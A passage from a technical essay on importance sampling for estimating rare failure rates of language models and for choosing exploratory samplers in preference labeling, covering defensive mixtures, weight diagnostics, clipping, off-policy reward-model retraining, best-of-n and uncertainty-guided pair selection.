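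The analyst estimates β by regressing f·π/q on e/q − 1 and takes the intercept as the estimate of μ. Using π/q in place of e/q gives the same estimate of μ, because α·π/q + (1 − α)·e/q always equals 1. In Hesterberg's normal example, regression on the weights with a defensive share of 0.1 reduced the error for the 99% probability from 24 percentage points to 0.27, the same as for the 1% probability. Fitting β and μ on the same labels introduces a small bias that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Demange-Chryst, Bachoc and Morio (2022), in *Efficient estimation of multiple expectations with the same sample*, note that fitting them on separate labels removes this bias.

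The gain from the control variate depends on how well e/q predicts failure. If all failures shared one value of e/q and all other outputs shared a different value, the regression would recover μ exactly. When e/q predicts failure poorly, the control variate contributes almost nothing, as in He and Owen's own rare-event simulation. It should have helped a lot in the example of Yu and colleagues, because their e was close to the ideal sampler everywhere, which made fπ − μe close to 0 everywhere. But they compared their method only with a defensive mixture that had no control variates.

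### What an even split can cost

With α = 0.5, the guarantee becomes

Var(μ̂_β) ≤ 2 · (the smaller of σ_π² and σ_e²) / n

The right-hand side is twice the variance that the better sampler would have given with all n labels. In the worst case, the other sampler's labels add no information, so only half the labels are useful and the standard error is 41% larger than if all n had come from the better sampler.

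An even split is the minimax choice for an analyst who doesn't know which sampler is better. If π is better, the variance is at most 1/α times what π alone would have given, and if e is better, it is at most 1/(1 − α) times what e alone would have given. These factors are 1.25 and 5 at α = 0.8, and 10 and 1.11 at α = 0.1. The larger of the two is smallest at α = 0.5, where both are 2. With J samplers, the same reasoning gives equal shares and a factor of J, so the variance can be much higher than the best sampler's if most of the samplers are poor.

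The factor of 2 is relative to the variances of the two samplers, so if both are high, the bound on the mixture's variance is high too. An even split also suits only an analyst who doesn't know which sampler is better. Someone with good evidence that e is better should give it more than half the labels, and He and Owen show how a pilot batch can supply such evidence.

The guarantee also requires the control variate. In the one-failure example with a constant ratio, σ² is 4μ² for e alone and 8.95μ² for the plain even mixture, 2.24 times as large. With the control variate, the mixture's σ² is at most 8μ², twice the value for e alone.

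### Exact shares and shared weights

Part of the noise in a mixture comes from the random number of outputs that each sampler contributes. An analyst who wants an even split can remove this noise by drawing exactly 500 outputs from π and 500 from e instead of tossing a coin for each of the 1,000 outputs. He and Owen show that these stratified draws can lower the variance but never raise it. In the example, they reduce σ² from 8.95μ² to 7.97μ² and the relative standard error from 9.5% to 8.9%, which brings the plain mixture just within the factor of 2. Stratifying requires no extra outputs, so there is little reason not to do it.

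The weight of an output should still be π/q, whichever sampler produced it. Giving on-policy outputs a weight of 1 and exploratory ones a weight of π/e would lose most of the benefit, because each failure among the 500 on-policy outputs would count 200 times as much as the same failure among the exploratory ones. Only about four batches in ten would contain such an on-policy failure, and the relative standard error would be 71% instead of 8.9%.

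Using π/q throughout is called the balance heuristic. Eric Veach and Leonidas Guibas introduced it in the 1990s to combine different ways of tracing light in computer graphics. Veach proved that no other rule for weighting the same draws can lower the variance by more than μ²(1/n_min − 1/n), where n_min is the smaller of the two sample sizes and n is their total. For 500 draws from each sampler, this limit is 0.001μ², while the total variance is about 0.008μ². Hera He and Art Owen point out that control variates remove this extra term when the comparison is with the best single sampler.

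Hesterberg's oil study combined these techniques. His simplified model simulated a three-month winter in which the utility had about a 0.3% chance of running short of oil. He drew half of 500 simulated winters from the ordinary distribution and half from seven samplers, one for each combination of months that could cause a shortage. With regression weights, this was 238 times as efficient as ordinary simulation for estimating the cost of shortages, about three times as efficient for total cost, and roughly as efficient for inventory levels. Without the half drawn from the ordinary distribution, the regression estimate would have done about 20 times worse than ordinary simulation on the quantities other than shortages, and the plain importance-sampling estimate about 3,000 times worse. Developers face the same problem with a labeling budget, because they usually want to estimate several error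 rates from one batch of labels.

### Mixing pairs, responses or tokens

The limit of 1/α applies to whatever unit the analyst mixes. So far that unit has been a single output, but raters usually compare two. Suppose the analyst wants an average over pairs in which both outputs come from π. The analyst can toss one coin per pair, drawing both outputs from π with probability α and otherwise drawing the pair from an exploratory distribution over pairs. No weight then exceeds 1/α. The exploratory pairs can consist of one output from π and one from e, so this design still allows direct comparisons between the two groups.

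With one toss per response, each output independently comes from π with probability α. Both outputs then come from π in a fraction α² of the pairs, so the limit rises from 1/α to 1/α². At α = 0.5, the limit is 4 instead of 2, which may be acceptable. For a conversation with ten replies and a separate toss for each, the limit at the same α would be about 1,000.

The third possibility is to mix the models at every token, drawing each one from

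α π(token | text so far) + (1 − α) e(token | text so far)

Token mixing applies the same formula to each token, and the probability of a whole output is the product of its token probabilities. Each token's factor in the weight can be as large as 1/α, so the limit on the weight for T tokens is (1/α)ᵀ. In all three designs, the limit is one over the share of units that come entirely from π. With token mixing that share is αᵀ, which is practically zero for outputs of ordinary length.

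| On-policy share α | One toss per pair | One toss per response | Mixing at every token, 100 tokens in total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 1.23 | 38,000 |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 1.56 | 5 billion |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

A weight reaches the last column only if e gives almost no probability to every token that π chose. Two versions of the same model agree on most tokens, and each of those tokens contributes a factor close to 1. But with α = 0.5, just ten tokens that e would hardly ever choose produce a weight of about 1,000. Yang and colleagues describe the same accumulation for samplers without mixing, where moderate mismatches at several steps can combine into a very large weight.

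Owen gives a small example of how quickly such products become extreme. He estimated the chance that a ten-task software project with random task times would take more than 70 days, and first made every task four times as long on average. One of the 10,000 simulations had 43% of the total weight. When he lengthened only the four tasks on the critical path, the variance fell to about 1/1,200 of that of ordinary simulation. Lengthening the other six tasks had added noise to the weights without making the overrun much more likely.

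Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use token mixing in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* to estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to a fixed query. They sample from an altered copy of the model that refuses less often. At each token they can mix the altered copy with the original, and they can also switch to the original entirely after a certain number of tokens. They justify the mixing by noting that any positive share of the original keeps the KL divergence from the original to the mixture finite. This is a weak guarantee, because with T tokens and a share α of the original, token mixing ensures only that the divergence is at most T log(1/α), which is 69 nats for 100 tokens at α = 0.5. Importance sampling needs roughly exp(KL) samples, by a rule that Owen quotes from Chatterjee and Diaconis, and exp(69) is about 10³⁰.

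Their method nevertheless worked well. On 313 harmful queries and five models, its estimates from 1,000 samples generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples, and overall it needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. This is probably because they tuned the strength of the alteration, the mixing share and the switching point together on a tenth of the queries, choosing the combination closest to the ideal sampler, rather than relying on the mixing to limit the variance. Their check leaves out queries for which the 10,000 ordinary samples contained no harmful answer, so it can't confirm the much smaller probabilities they also report, some below one in a billion.

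An analyst can use a tuned sampler and still limit the weights by treating that sampler, including any token mixing it uses, as e and choosing randomly between e and π once per response or per pair. This requires the probability of each complete output under both samplers, which takes one extra scoring pass per output but no additional labels.

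## When a small standard error is misleading

Analysts normally judge an estimate by its standard error, but they compute both from the same labels. If the sample is missing an important kind of failure, the estimate will be too low and the standard error too small, and the analyst can't detect either mistake from the labels. This is estimator-tail risk, in which a few rare outputs with large weights would change the estimate but happen to be missing from the sample.

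### A failure that the sampler neglects

The earlier example had one failure, with probability 0.001 under π and 0.2 under e. If there is also a second failure, with probability 0.001 under π and 0.000001 under e, the true failure rate under π is 0.002. For instance, e could be a copy of the model that developers have altered so that it rarely refuses. The first failure might then be a harmful answer, and the second a needless refusal.

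With 1,000 labels and α = 0, raters see the first failure about 200 times. Each case has a weight of 0.005, so together they add 0.001 to the estimate. The sample has a (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰⁰, or 99.9%, chance of containing no case of the second failure. The analyst then reports half the true rate of 0.002 with a relative standard error of 6%, which puts the estimate about 16 standard errors below the true rate. In the remaining 0.1% of batches, the second failure appears with a weight of 1,000 and the estimated failure rate is just over 100%. The estimate is correct on average across batches, but no single batch gives a figure near 0.002.

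An even split reduces the second failure's weight from 1,000 to 2, because no weight can exceed 1/α. But 1,000 labels contain only 0.5 cases of this failure on average, so the chance of seeing it at all is about 39%. In the other 61% of batches, the analyst again reports a rate of about 0.001, with a standard error of 9.5%. Seeing the failure once raises the estimate to 0.003, and seeing it twice raises it to 0.005. The true relative standard error is 71%, the same as with on-policy labels alone. Capping the weights limits how far one output can move the estimate, but it doesn't guarantee that the output will appear in the sample. A 95% chance of seeing the second failure requires about 3,000 labels at α = 1, 6,000 at α = 0.5 and 3 million at α = 0.

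On-policy labels at least give an upper limit on the failure rate. If none of 500 on-policy outputs fails, the true rate is below 0.6% with 95% confidence, whatever e misses. Reporting this limit alongside the estimate of 0.1% gives a much fairer picture than reporting only the 9.5% standard error. At α = 0, there are no on-policy labels from which to calculate the limit.

*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this point. If a sampler produces an event far less often than the target does, there are sample sizes at which ordinary sampling works and importance sampling fails. For the second failure, the proof gives a sample size of about 32,000. Ordinary sampling would then find around 32 cases, enough for a relative standard error of 18%, while sampling from e alone would have a 97% chance of finding none.

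### How many outputs are enough

The rule that importance sampling needs roughly exp(KL) samples comes from *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015). Let L be the KL divergence of the target from the sampler, which is the average log weight of outputs drawn from the target. If t is large compared with the usual variation in the log weight, exp(L + t) samples are enough and exp(L − t) are too few.

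At 10 nats, the rule's sample size, exp(KL), is about 22,000 outputs. In the simplest case, the target is the sampler restricted to a set of outputs that has a total probability of 1 in 22,000 under the sampler. A sample of 22,000 then contains one output from that set on average, and 37% of such samples contain none. A relative standard error of 10% requires 100 outputs from the set, and so about 2.2 million draws. The rule therefore gives the sample size at which importance sampling begins to work, which is too small for an accurate estimate.

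For pairs of sampled outputs, the divergence doubles to 20 nats, so the number of pairs needed is about exp(20), or 5 × 10⁸, which is more than any labeling project could afford.

Chatterjee and Diaconis illustrate the danger with coin tosses. Each draw from the sampler is 100 tosses of a fair coin, and the target is 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The KL divergence is 8.2 nats, so the threshold is about 3,700 draws. They estimated the target's total probability, which is known to equal 1. With 1,000 draws, the highest number of heads is typically about 66, but the target produces 66 or fewer only about 22% of the time. The sample therefore misses most of the target, and the estimate is usually far below 1, but they found that the estimated standard error stayed fairly small.

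They also prove that no threshold on the estimated variance can reliably show that a sample is large enough. For any tolerance, there is a sample size, the same for every sampler and target, by which the estimated variance will probably have fallen below that tolerance. But the sample size actually needed can be arbitrarily large. The proof has little direct practical relevance, since its sample size for a tolerance of 0.1 is about 10³⁰³, but the coin example shows the same problem at ordinary sample sizes.

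The true variance has the opposite fault of overstating how many draws are needed. In the coin example, a rule based on it would require about 2.8 million draws instead of 3,700. *Entropy minimizing distributions are worst-case optimal importance proposals* (2022) shows that the advantage of the KL figure over the variance figure can be arbitrarily large. The KL figure is still rough here, because the log weight varies by about 3.9 nats around its average, a factor of almost 50 in either direction.

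For rare failures, the relevant divergence is between the target's failures and the sampler, and the KL rule can be badly wrong. In the two-failure example at α = 0, this divergence is 7.0 nats, so by the KL rule about 1,100 labels should be enough. Yet a sample of 1,000 labels misses half of the failure rate 99.9% of the time. The 7.0 is an average of two very different log weights, 0.9 for the first failure and 13.1 for the second.

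Beh and colleagues replace the average with an exact condition on the ratio of a failure's share of the target's failures to its probability under the sampler. Importance sampling works only if this ratio is much smaller than n for nearly all failures drawn at random from those the target produces. The second failure makes up half of π's failures, so its ratio is 0.5/0.000001, or 500,000, and n has to be much larger than that. At α = 0.5, n has to be much larger than 1,000. An analyst who has only a sample from e can't check the condition, because it concerns failures drawn from the target.

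### What the weight diagnostics miss

Statisticians have several standard checks for unstable weights. The most common is the effective sample size, the number of draws from the target that would give the same variance. The usual formula is

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

which equals n if all the weights are equal and falls toward 1 as one weight dominates. A second check is the largest weight as a share of the total. Chatterjee and Diaconis propose averaging this share over repeated simulations and accepting the sample size if the average is below a threshold such as 1%.

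The table shows both checks for the two-failure example with 1,000 labels, assuming all outputs without a failure have the same weight. It compares batches that miss the second failure with batches that include it once.

| | α = 0, missed | α = 0, seen once | α = 0.5, missed | α = 0.5, seen once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of batches | 99.9% | 0.1% | 61% | 30% |
| Estimated failure rate (true rate 0.2%) | 0.1% | 100% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
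| Reported relative standard error | 6.3% | 100% | 9.5% | 67% |
| Effective sample size | 802 | 4 | 901 | 901 |
| Largest share of all weight | 0.12% | 50% | 0.11% | 0.20% |
| Largest share of the failures' weight | 0.5% | 99.9% | 1% | 67% |

At α = 0, both checks look normal in almost every batch and show a problem only after the rare output has appeared. The true effective sample size for the failure rate is 2, not 802. At α = 0.5, the checks on all the weights hardly change when the second failure appears, even though the estimate triples. Only the share computed from the failures' weights shows that one label accounts for two thirds of the estimate. This share is the most useful row for an analyst, but it also looks normal if the failure is missing.

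In *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) trace the formula's faults to the approximations behind it. The formula contains only the weights, so it gives the same value for every quantity estimated from the sample. That value can't fall below 1, even if the variance is infinite and the true effective sample size is 0. It also can't exceed n, although good exploratory labels can be worth far more than on-policy ones. For the first failure alone, 1,000 labels from e are worth about 250,000 on-policy labels, but the formula gives about 800.

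An estimate can be unreliable even when its effective sample size is high and correctly calculated. Elvira and colleagues consider a sampler identical to the target, so that every weight is 1 and the effective sample size is exactly n. The relative error of the estimate still grows without limit as the event becomes rarer. Similarly, the even split in the table has a true effective sample size of 996, but 1,000 on-policy labels are too few to estimate a failure rate of 0.002.

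One remedy is to multiply each weight by |f| before applying the formula, as Elvira and colleagues propose. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) credits the same formula to Owen. For a yes-or-no failure, the remedy uses only the weights of the observed failures. At α = 0 it gives about 200, the number of times raters saw the first failure.

Chatterjee and Diaconis give their own counterexample to the largest-share check. The sampler picks one of N points with equal probability, while the target puts about half its probability on a single point. With a million points and 1,000 draws, the sample misses that point 99.9% of the time. Every weight in the sample is then 0.5, and the largest share of the total weight is 0.1%.

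In that case, the average weight reveals the problem, because it is 0.5 when it should be close to 1. The same check misses the second failure, which makes up only 0.1% of π's outputs. If the sample contains none of these outputs, the average weight is about 0.999, and that shortfall is too small to distinguish from ordinary sampling noise, which moves the average by 0.016. The average weight reveals a missing part of the target only if that part is large, so it doesn't detect missing rare failures.

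The third diagnostic is the Pareto-k statistic. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues, 2015) fits a curve to the largest weights, about 95 of them in a sample of 1,000, and uses its shape parameter k to judge how heavy the tail is. If k is above 0.5, the fitted tail has infinite variance, and the error of the ordinary estimate shrinks with the number of samples n as n^(k−1). Halving the error normally takes four times as many samples, but about ten times as many at k = 0.7 and about a thousand times as many at k = 0.9. The paper recommends treating an estimate as unreliable if k is above 0.7, and *Exploring Pareto smoothing in sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats both thresholds.

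The Pareto-k statistic can detect an unreliable estimate even when the weights have a theoretical limit. Vehtari and colleagues point out that the limit can be so high that the estimate behaves as if the variance were infinite. Token mixing, which has a limit of (1/α)ᵀ, may well have this problem. But the statistic extrapolates from the large weights in the sample, so it works only if the missing weights continue the same curve. The second failure's weight of 1,000 is far from the curve through weights of about 1.25. In the earlier example of failures with different lengths, the sampler has a k of 0.57, but only failures longer than 20 tokens would reveal this, and they make up one in a million failures.

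### Checking outputs from the target

Chatterjee and Diaconis address problems where the target is hard to sample. They warn against estimating the KL divergence from the weighted sample, because that estimate would depend on the same missing outputs. When developers estimate a failure rate under the current policy, the target is π, which they can sample freely. They can therefore estimate the divergence by averaging log(π/q) over these outputs, without importance weights or labels.

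The individual ratios are more informative than the average. Suppose developers draw 10,000 unlabeled outputs from π and compute the ratio π/e for each one. About ten will show the second failure, each with a ratio of 1,000, while every other output will have a ratio of at most 1.25. Labeling the ten outputs with the highest ratios would reveal this failure, which takes 3,000 randomly chosen on-policy labels to find with 95% probability.

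In practice, many harmless outputs will also have high ratios, because two models can differ in style and small differences add up over a long output. The method also can't find a failure that e produces about as often as π does. Still, it mostly requires computation, and it checks the part of the output space where the estimate from e is weakest. If high ratios are common, the analyst can increase α or add a second exploratory sampler before buying most of the labels.

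### Clipping hides the problem

Analysts often reduce the largest weights to make an estimate more stable. Vehtari and colleagues describe one rule that caps every weight at √n times the average weight, which makes the variance finite as long as the weights have a finite average. In the two-failure example at α = 0, the cap in the rare batch that contains the second failure is about 63, so the estimated rate is 6.4% instead of 100%. The cap makes the results less variable by removing nearly all of the second failure's contribution, which lowers the average estimate over all batches from the true rate of 0.2% to 0.106%.

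Vehtari and colleagues found that this cap can be too severe. Their own method replaces the largest weights with evenly spaced values from the fitted curve, and it usually gave smaller errors in their simulations. But no weight can exceed the largest one observed, so the method can't make up for a kind of output that is absent from the sample.

Another option is flattening, which raises every weight to a power η between 0 and 1. At η = 1 the weights are unchanged, and at η = 0 they all become 1, which removes the correction. Values in between reduce variance but add bias, so an analyst who clips or flattens should report the estimate with and without the adjustment. A large difference means that a few outputs strongly affect the estimate, but a small difference doesn't rule out that the sample is missing important outputs.

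### Samplers learned from earlier labels

Developers often build an exploratory sampler from failures they have already found. If all of those failures are of the first kind, the sampler is unlikely to produce the second kind, and more labels from it will only make the wrong estimate look more precise.

*Error Bounds for Importance Sampling with Estimated Proposal Distributions* separates the error from having few labels from the error in the learned sampler. Let D be the expected total absolute difference between the sampler's probabilities and those it is meant to match. The average error of the estimate is at most

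(‖f‖ / √n) · (1 + (4nD)^(1/3))^(3/2)

where ‖f‖ is the square root of the average of f² under the target. As n grows, this approaches 2‖f‖√D instead of 0. For a failure rate μ, ‖f‖ is √μ, so a sampler that imitates π would need D below μ/400 to guarantee an average error of at most 10% of μ. With μ = 0.002, that is 0.000005. If the sampler instead imitates the ideal sampler, which produces only failures in π's proportions, D can be as large as 0.0025. A sampler that produces only the first failure has a D of 1, so the bound guarantees nothing.

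This floor is a worst-case result. For every n, the paper constructs a target on which the average error stays above a fixed constant, but the target changes with n. A fixed sampler that gives every failure some probability still converges eventually, though this can take millions of labels, as in the second failure.

Adding a fixed defensive component restores the usual 1/√n rate. Under the tradeoff described earlier, the best defensive share shrinks with the square root of the learned sampler's error, so if the error falls to a quarter, the share should be halved. The proofs concern continuous variables and require a defensive component with heavier tails than the target, so they don't give a numerical α for language models. They are still a reason not to drop on-policy labels as soon as a learned sampler looks accurate.

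### Reusing labels after the policy has moved

Developers can try to reweight labels from an earlier round toward the new policy, with π_old as the sampler and π_new as the target. By the exp(KL) rule, this soon becomes impractical as the policies diverge. The 278,496 pairs that Ackermann and colleagues used are enough only up to a KL divergence of 12.5 nats for pairs, or about 6.3 nats for single outputs. Their plots include training runs that moved as far as about 80 nats.

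Ackermann and colleagues nevertheless report large gains from their method, Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling. In the main experiment, they fine-tuned Pythia 1B, a small open language model, to summarize Reddit posts, and sampled all the output pairs from the fine-tuned model, which was the starting policy. An 8-billion-parameter gold reward model replaced human raters and always labeled the higher-scoring output as preferred, so the labels contained no rater noise. After every 100,000 samples of reinforcement learning, they retrained the reward model on the same pairs, with weights that favored the latest policy's outputs. They then continued training with that policy as the new reference for the KL penalty.

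The gold model, also used as the judge, rated the starting policy's summaries above the reference summaries 17.8% of the time. Standard reinforcement learning raised this win rate to 62.9%, two stages of the new method to 71.4%, and three stages to 73.6%. These are averages over three runs, with standard deviations of two to three points. The three-stage version used the same number of reinforcement learning samples as the standard method and no extra labels. In a single run with GPT-4.1 nano as both labeler and judge, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. Larger summarization models also improved, but the gains on a chatbot task were only about three to four points.

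The method is less clearly a success for importance weighting. The same paper's theoretical bound on the reward model's excess error is proportional to the largest weight divided by the square root of the number of labels. If the largest weight doubles, it therefore takes four times as many labels to keep the same bound, and the raw weights of whole outputs can be extremely large. To reduce them, Ackermann and colleagues first compared the new policy with a mixture of 90% of the old pair distribution and 10% of the new one, which limits every weight to 10. They then raised the weights to the power 0.001.

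The largest possible weight after both steps is 10^0.001, or 1.0023, so weighting could make a label count for at most 0.23% more. Weights could fall a little further below 1. A pair that was e¹⁰⁰ times less likely under the new policy would get a weight of about 0.9, and a pair would have to be about 10³⁰¹ times less likely to get a weight of one half.

Ackermann and colleagues liken the flattening to taking the geometric mean of the ratios for individual tokens. Their chatbot outputs had 106 tokens, so for a pair of outputs the geometric mean would correspond to a power of 1/212, or about 0.005. The power they used is smaller, so it flattens the ratios more. They also tried several powers from 0.001 to 0.03, and the win rates ranged from 70.0% to 74.4% with no clear trend, compared with 64.4% for standard training. These results, from one run per setting, show that the method isn't very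 sensitive to the power, but they don't show that the weights caused the improvement.

The single-run comparison described earlier suggests a different cause. Moving the KL reference while keeping the original reward model produced 7.9 of the 9.0 points that the two-stage method gained over standard training. The remaining 1.1 points are less than the usual variation between runs. A third stage added 3.1 points, but some of that may come from the longer training. Weakening the original KL penalty also helped, but less than the full method.

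Full weighting worked in a toy problem from the same paper, where the policy chose a point in two dimensions and the reward model was a tiny neural network. Three rounds of retraining with unflattened weights brought the policy close to the optimum, while standard training stalled. Weighting can correct a reward model, then, if the old sample covers the places where the new policy goes. For whole outputs of a language model, the weights vary so much that the experimenters had to remove almost all of the correction to make training stable. The results support moving the KL reference and perhaps slightly favoring old labels on outputs that resemble the new policy's, but they don't show that reweighting can replace new labels.

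Old labels can still be useful if developers buy some new ones. Suppose they have 9,000 labels from π_old and add 1,000 from π_new, with each label covering one output. The sampler q for the whole collection is then 0.9π_old + 0.1π_new, so no weight exceeds 10. In the simplest case, where the new policy has concentrated on a subset of the old one's outputs, a move of 2 nats leaves about 1,200 relevant outputs among the old labels, which more than doubles the value of the new batch. After a move of 10 nats, the old labels contain an average of 0.4 relevant outputs, so almost all the useful information comes from the new labels.

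Ackermann and colleagues note that their method for reusing labels needs the old policy's probability for every labeled output, which is unavailable for outputs from an unknown model. Developers who may want to reuse labels should therefore save each output's log-probability and the exact model version and temperature that produced it.

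## Choosing the exploratory sampler

The formulas so far have taken the exploratory sampler e as given. Developers choosing one need to know whether it produces the outputs that training is moving toward, whether they can compute its probabilities for the importance weights, whether people can judge its outputs, and how many outputs it must generate for each one they label. The table compares six options. One uses an optimism bonus, a term that developers add during training to raise the probability of outputs the policy has rarely produced.

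| Exploratory sampler | Moves toward high scores? | Known probabilities? | Can people judge the outputs? | Outputs generated per labeled output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Higher temperature | No | Yes | Less well as the temperature rises | 1 |
| Reference model or older checkpoint | No | Yes, if developers kept the model | Yes | 1, or none if they reuse old outputs |
| Another model | Only by chance | Only with access to its token probabilities | Yes | 1 |
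| Best-of-n | Yes | Yes, from the ranking of scores | Yes | n |
| Policy trained with an optimism bonus | Partly | Yes | Usually | 1, plus a training run |
| Pairs chosen for reward-model uncertainty | Partly | Only by simulation | Usually | 8, with 16 candidates per pair |

### Higher temperatures and other models

Raising the temperature is the easiest change. Sampling at temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1, so unlikely tokens become more common. Suppose each of 100 tokens is a choice between a usual token with probability 99% and an unusual one with probability 1%. At T = 2, the unusual token's probability rises to 9%, and the average output contains nine unusual tokens instead of one. A failure that consists of one particular unusual token in an otherwise ordinary output becomes about 500 times rarer. Only failures that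 can occur alongside many other unusual tokens become more common, and raters have to find them in more garbled text.

The reference model and older checkpoints write readable text, but training has already moved away from their outputs. Comparing current outputs with theirs also yields little information, because raters nearly always prefer the current ones. Suppose two outputs of the current policy have true scores of 6 and 5, and an old model's output has a score of 0. Raters will prefer the two current outputs to the old one 99.8% and 99.3% of the time. Measuring the difference between the current outputs by comparing each with the old one takes over 200 times as many labels as comparing them directly. For this reason, *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) criticizes several training methods that draw one output of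 every pair from the reference model.

A small experiment is consistent with this. In *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained one policy on pairs from the current policy and another on pairs with one output from the previous policy and one from the original model. After three rounds, the win rates were close, at 92.5% and 91.7%, but the average reward was 0.21 for the policy trained on current-policy pairs and −2.63 for the other.

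A different company's model may supply good answers that π rarely writes. However, it wasn't trained against this reward model, so it has no particular tendency to produce outputs that exploit it. If the provider doesn't reveal token probabilities, developers can't compute importance weights, so they can use the model's outputs to look for failures but not to estimate how common those failures are.

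### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n uses the reward model to choose which outputs people see. To find its probability of keeping a particular output y, let F be the share of π's outputs to the same prompt that score lower than y, and ignore ties. Any of the n draws can be y, and the other n − 1 must all score lower, which happens with probability Fⁿ⁻¹. Therefore

e(y | x) = n · Fⁿ⁻¹ · π(y | x)

The ratio of e to π is at most n, and only the top-scoring output, with F = 1, reaches that limit. At n = 256, about the top 2% of outputs are more likely under e than under π, and the rest are less likely.

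Suppose an exploit has probability 0.0001 under π on every prompt and outscores everything else. The chance that 256 draws include at least one exploit is 1 − 0.9999²⁵⁶, or about 2.5%, and best-of-256 keeps it whenever it appears. Raters labeling 1,000 of these picks would see about 25 exploits on average, compared with 0.1 in 1,000 on-policy outputs. Even at α = 0.8, with only 200 of the 1,000 labels going to best-of-256 picks, they would see about five.

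The importance weights are unusually simple, because π cancels:

π/q = 1 / ( α + (1 − α) · n · Fⁿ⁻¹ )

Developers need only F, not token probabilities, and they can estimate it by scoring extra unlabeled outputs to the same prompt. With α = 0.8 and n = 256, the exploit's weight is about 0.02, and a low-scoring output's weight is 1.25. When n is large, the estimate of F has to be precise. For example, if an output beats 99.6% of the others, scoring 1,000 extra outputs gives e/π only to within about 50%.

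Best-of-n works badly if n is too large or too small for how highly the failure scores. Best-of-256 makes an output at the 95th percentile of scores about 1,900 times rarer than it is under π, because at least one of the other 255 samples nearly always scores higher. Best-of-20 makes the same output 7.5 times as common. The best n is roughly 1/(1 − F), where F is the fraction of π's outputs that score below the failure. Developers who don't know F can vary n from prompt to prompt and average the densities over the values of n.

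The main burden is generation, since 200 picks from best-of-256 require 51,200 outputs. This mostly takes compute, and people still read only the 200 picks. The picks are also ordinary outputs of π, so their source doesn't make them harder to judge. Best-of-n is therefore a good first choice for e when developers want training labels. However, it can't find good answers that the reward model scores too low, and it can approximate the policy only through a limited amount of further training, because n has to grow exponentially with the KL divergence.

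### Choosing pairs by reward-model uncertainty

Best-of-n selects the highest-scoring outputs for labeling, even if the reward model already scores them correctly. Developers can instead look for pairs that the reward model has too little data to compare. A single reward model can't identify these pairs, because a prediction that each output has a 50% chance of winning could mean that the outputs are equally good or that the labels so far provide little information about them.

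An ensemble can distinguish these cases. Developers train several reward models on the same labels from different random starting weights and compare their predictions. If ten models all predict 50%, the variance of the predictions is 0 and another label would provide little information. If five predict 10% and five predict 90%, the average is still 50%, but the variance is 0.16 and a label would help show which group is right. An epistemic neural network generalizes this idea with an additional input, called an epistemic index, that selects one of many reward functions compatible with the labels. An ensemble is the simplest version, in which the index is the model's number.

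Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (*Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, 2024) tested several ways to choose two outputs from 100 samples of Gemini Nano, a small Google language model. A reward model built on the larger Gemini Pro supplied the preference labels in place of human raters. One method, infomax, chose the pair whose predictions varied most across an ensemble of ten small networks. Double Thompson sampling picked a network at random and took its highest-scoring output, then picked more networks until one of them ranked a different output highest. It therefore favored outputs that had some chance of being the best.

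Double Thompson sampling matched the performance of ordinary sampling at 30,000 labels with about a tenth as many. Infomax did very well early but later fell far behind, possibly because it kept selecting uncertain pairs that had no bearing on which output was best. The best method without uncertainty estimates, which favored high scores, also did much worse than double Thompson sampling. The language model never changed in these experiments. The team measured performance by using each reward model for best-of-100 sampling.

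Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, took a selection rule from the classical design of experiments. They treat the reward as a weighted sum of features from the reward model's last layer. A comparison between outputs with feature vectors φ₁ and φ₂ then adds

p(1 − p) · (φ₁ − φ₂)(φ₁ − φ₂)ᵀ

to the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how precisely the labels determine the weights. Here p is the predicted chance that the first output wins. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the outputs are evenly matched, while the rest of the expression favors outputs with very different features. The rule selects the batch of comparisons that gives the matrix the largest determinant.

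In tests with three open language models and gold reward models as raters, this rule and a variant that accounts for earlier labels did better than the six alternatives. Smaller batches with more frequent retraining helped, as did comparing replies to different prompts. People may find such comparisons much harder, such as deciding whether a good recipe is better than a good poem, but the experiment couldn't show this because reward models did the judging. Liu and colleagues also warn that researchers have not fully studied how well such approximations work when the reward model is a deep network.

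Pairs chosen for uncertainty have no simple density, because each choice depends on the other candidates. With 16 candidates there are 120 possible pairs, so selection makes any pair at most 120 times as likely as drawing two outputs directly. To get the actual probability, developers would have to repeat the selection many times with new unlabeled candidates. More seriously, the members of an ensemble can all make the same mistake. If they all give an exploit a high score, the variance is low and infomax does not select it, while best-of-n does.

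Uncertain pairs may also be hard for people to judge if they don't know which difference matters. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a robot's preference questions came with an explanation of what to pay attention to. In the user study, these explanations significantly improved how well the robot recovered the intended reward.

### *Efficient Exploration at Scale*

The largest reported saving in labels comes from *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind project that combined uncertainty-guided selection with continual training. The project started from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and used 200,000 training prompts. A reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback supplied the preferences, with random noise that followed the Bradley-Terry formula.

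For each prompt, the current policy generated 16 outputs, choosing each token from the five most likely. An ensemble of 100 small networks on top of a shared language model then selected the pair whose predicted preference had the highest variance. When the prompt asked whether a comment was positive or negative, the lowest-variance pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the highest-variance pair was "positive" and "Neutral". The team updated both the reward model and the policy after every 64 labels.

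With fewer than 20,000 labels, this method matched the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000. In offline training, all the labeled outputs came from the starting model. The paper also projects a thousandfold saving, with one million labels doing the work of a billion, but this is an extrapolation. The team fitted the curve

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 (n/a)^(−b)

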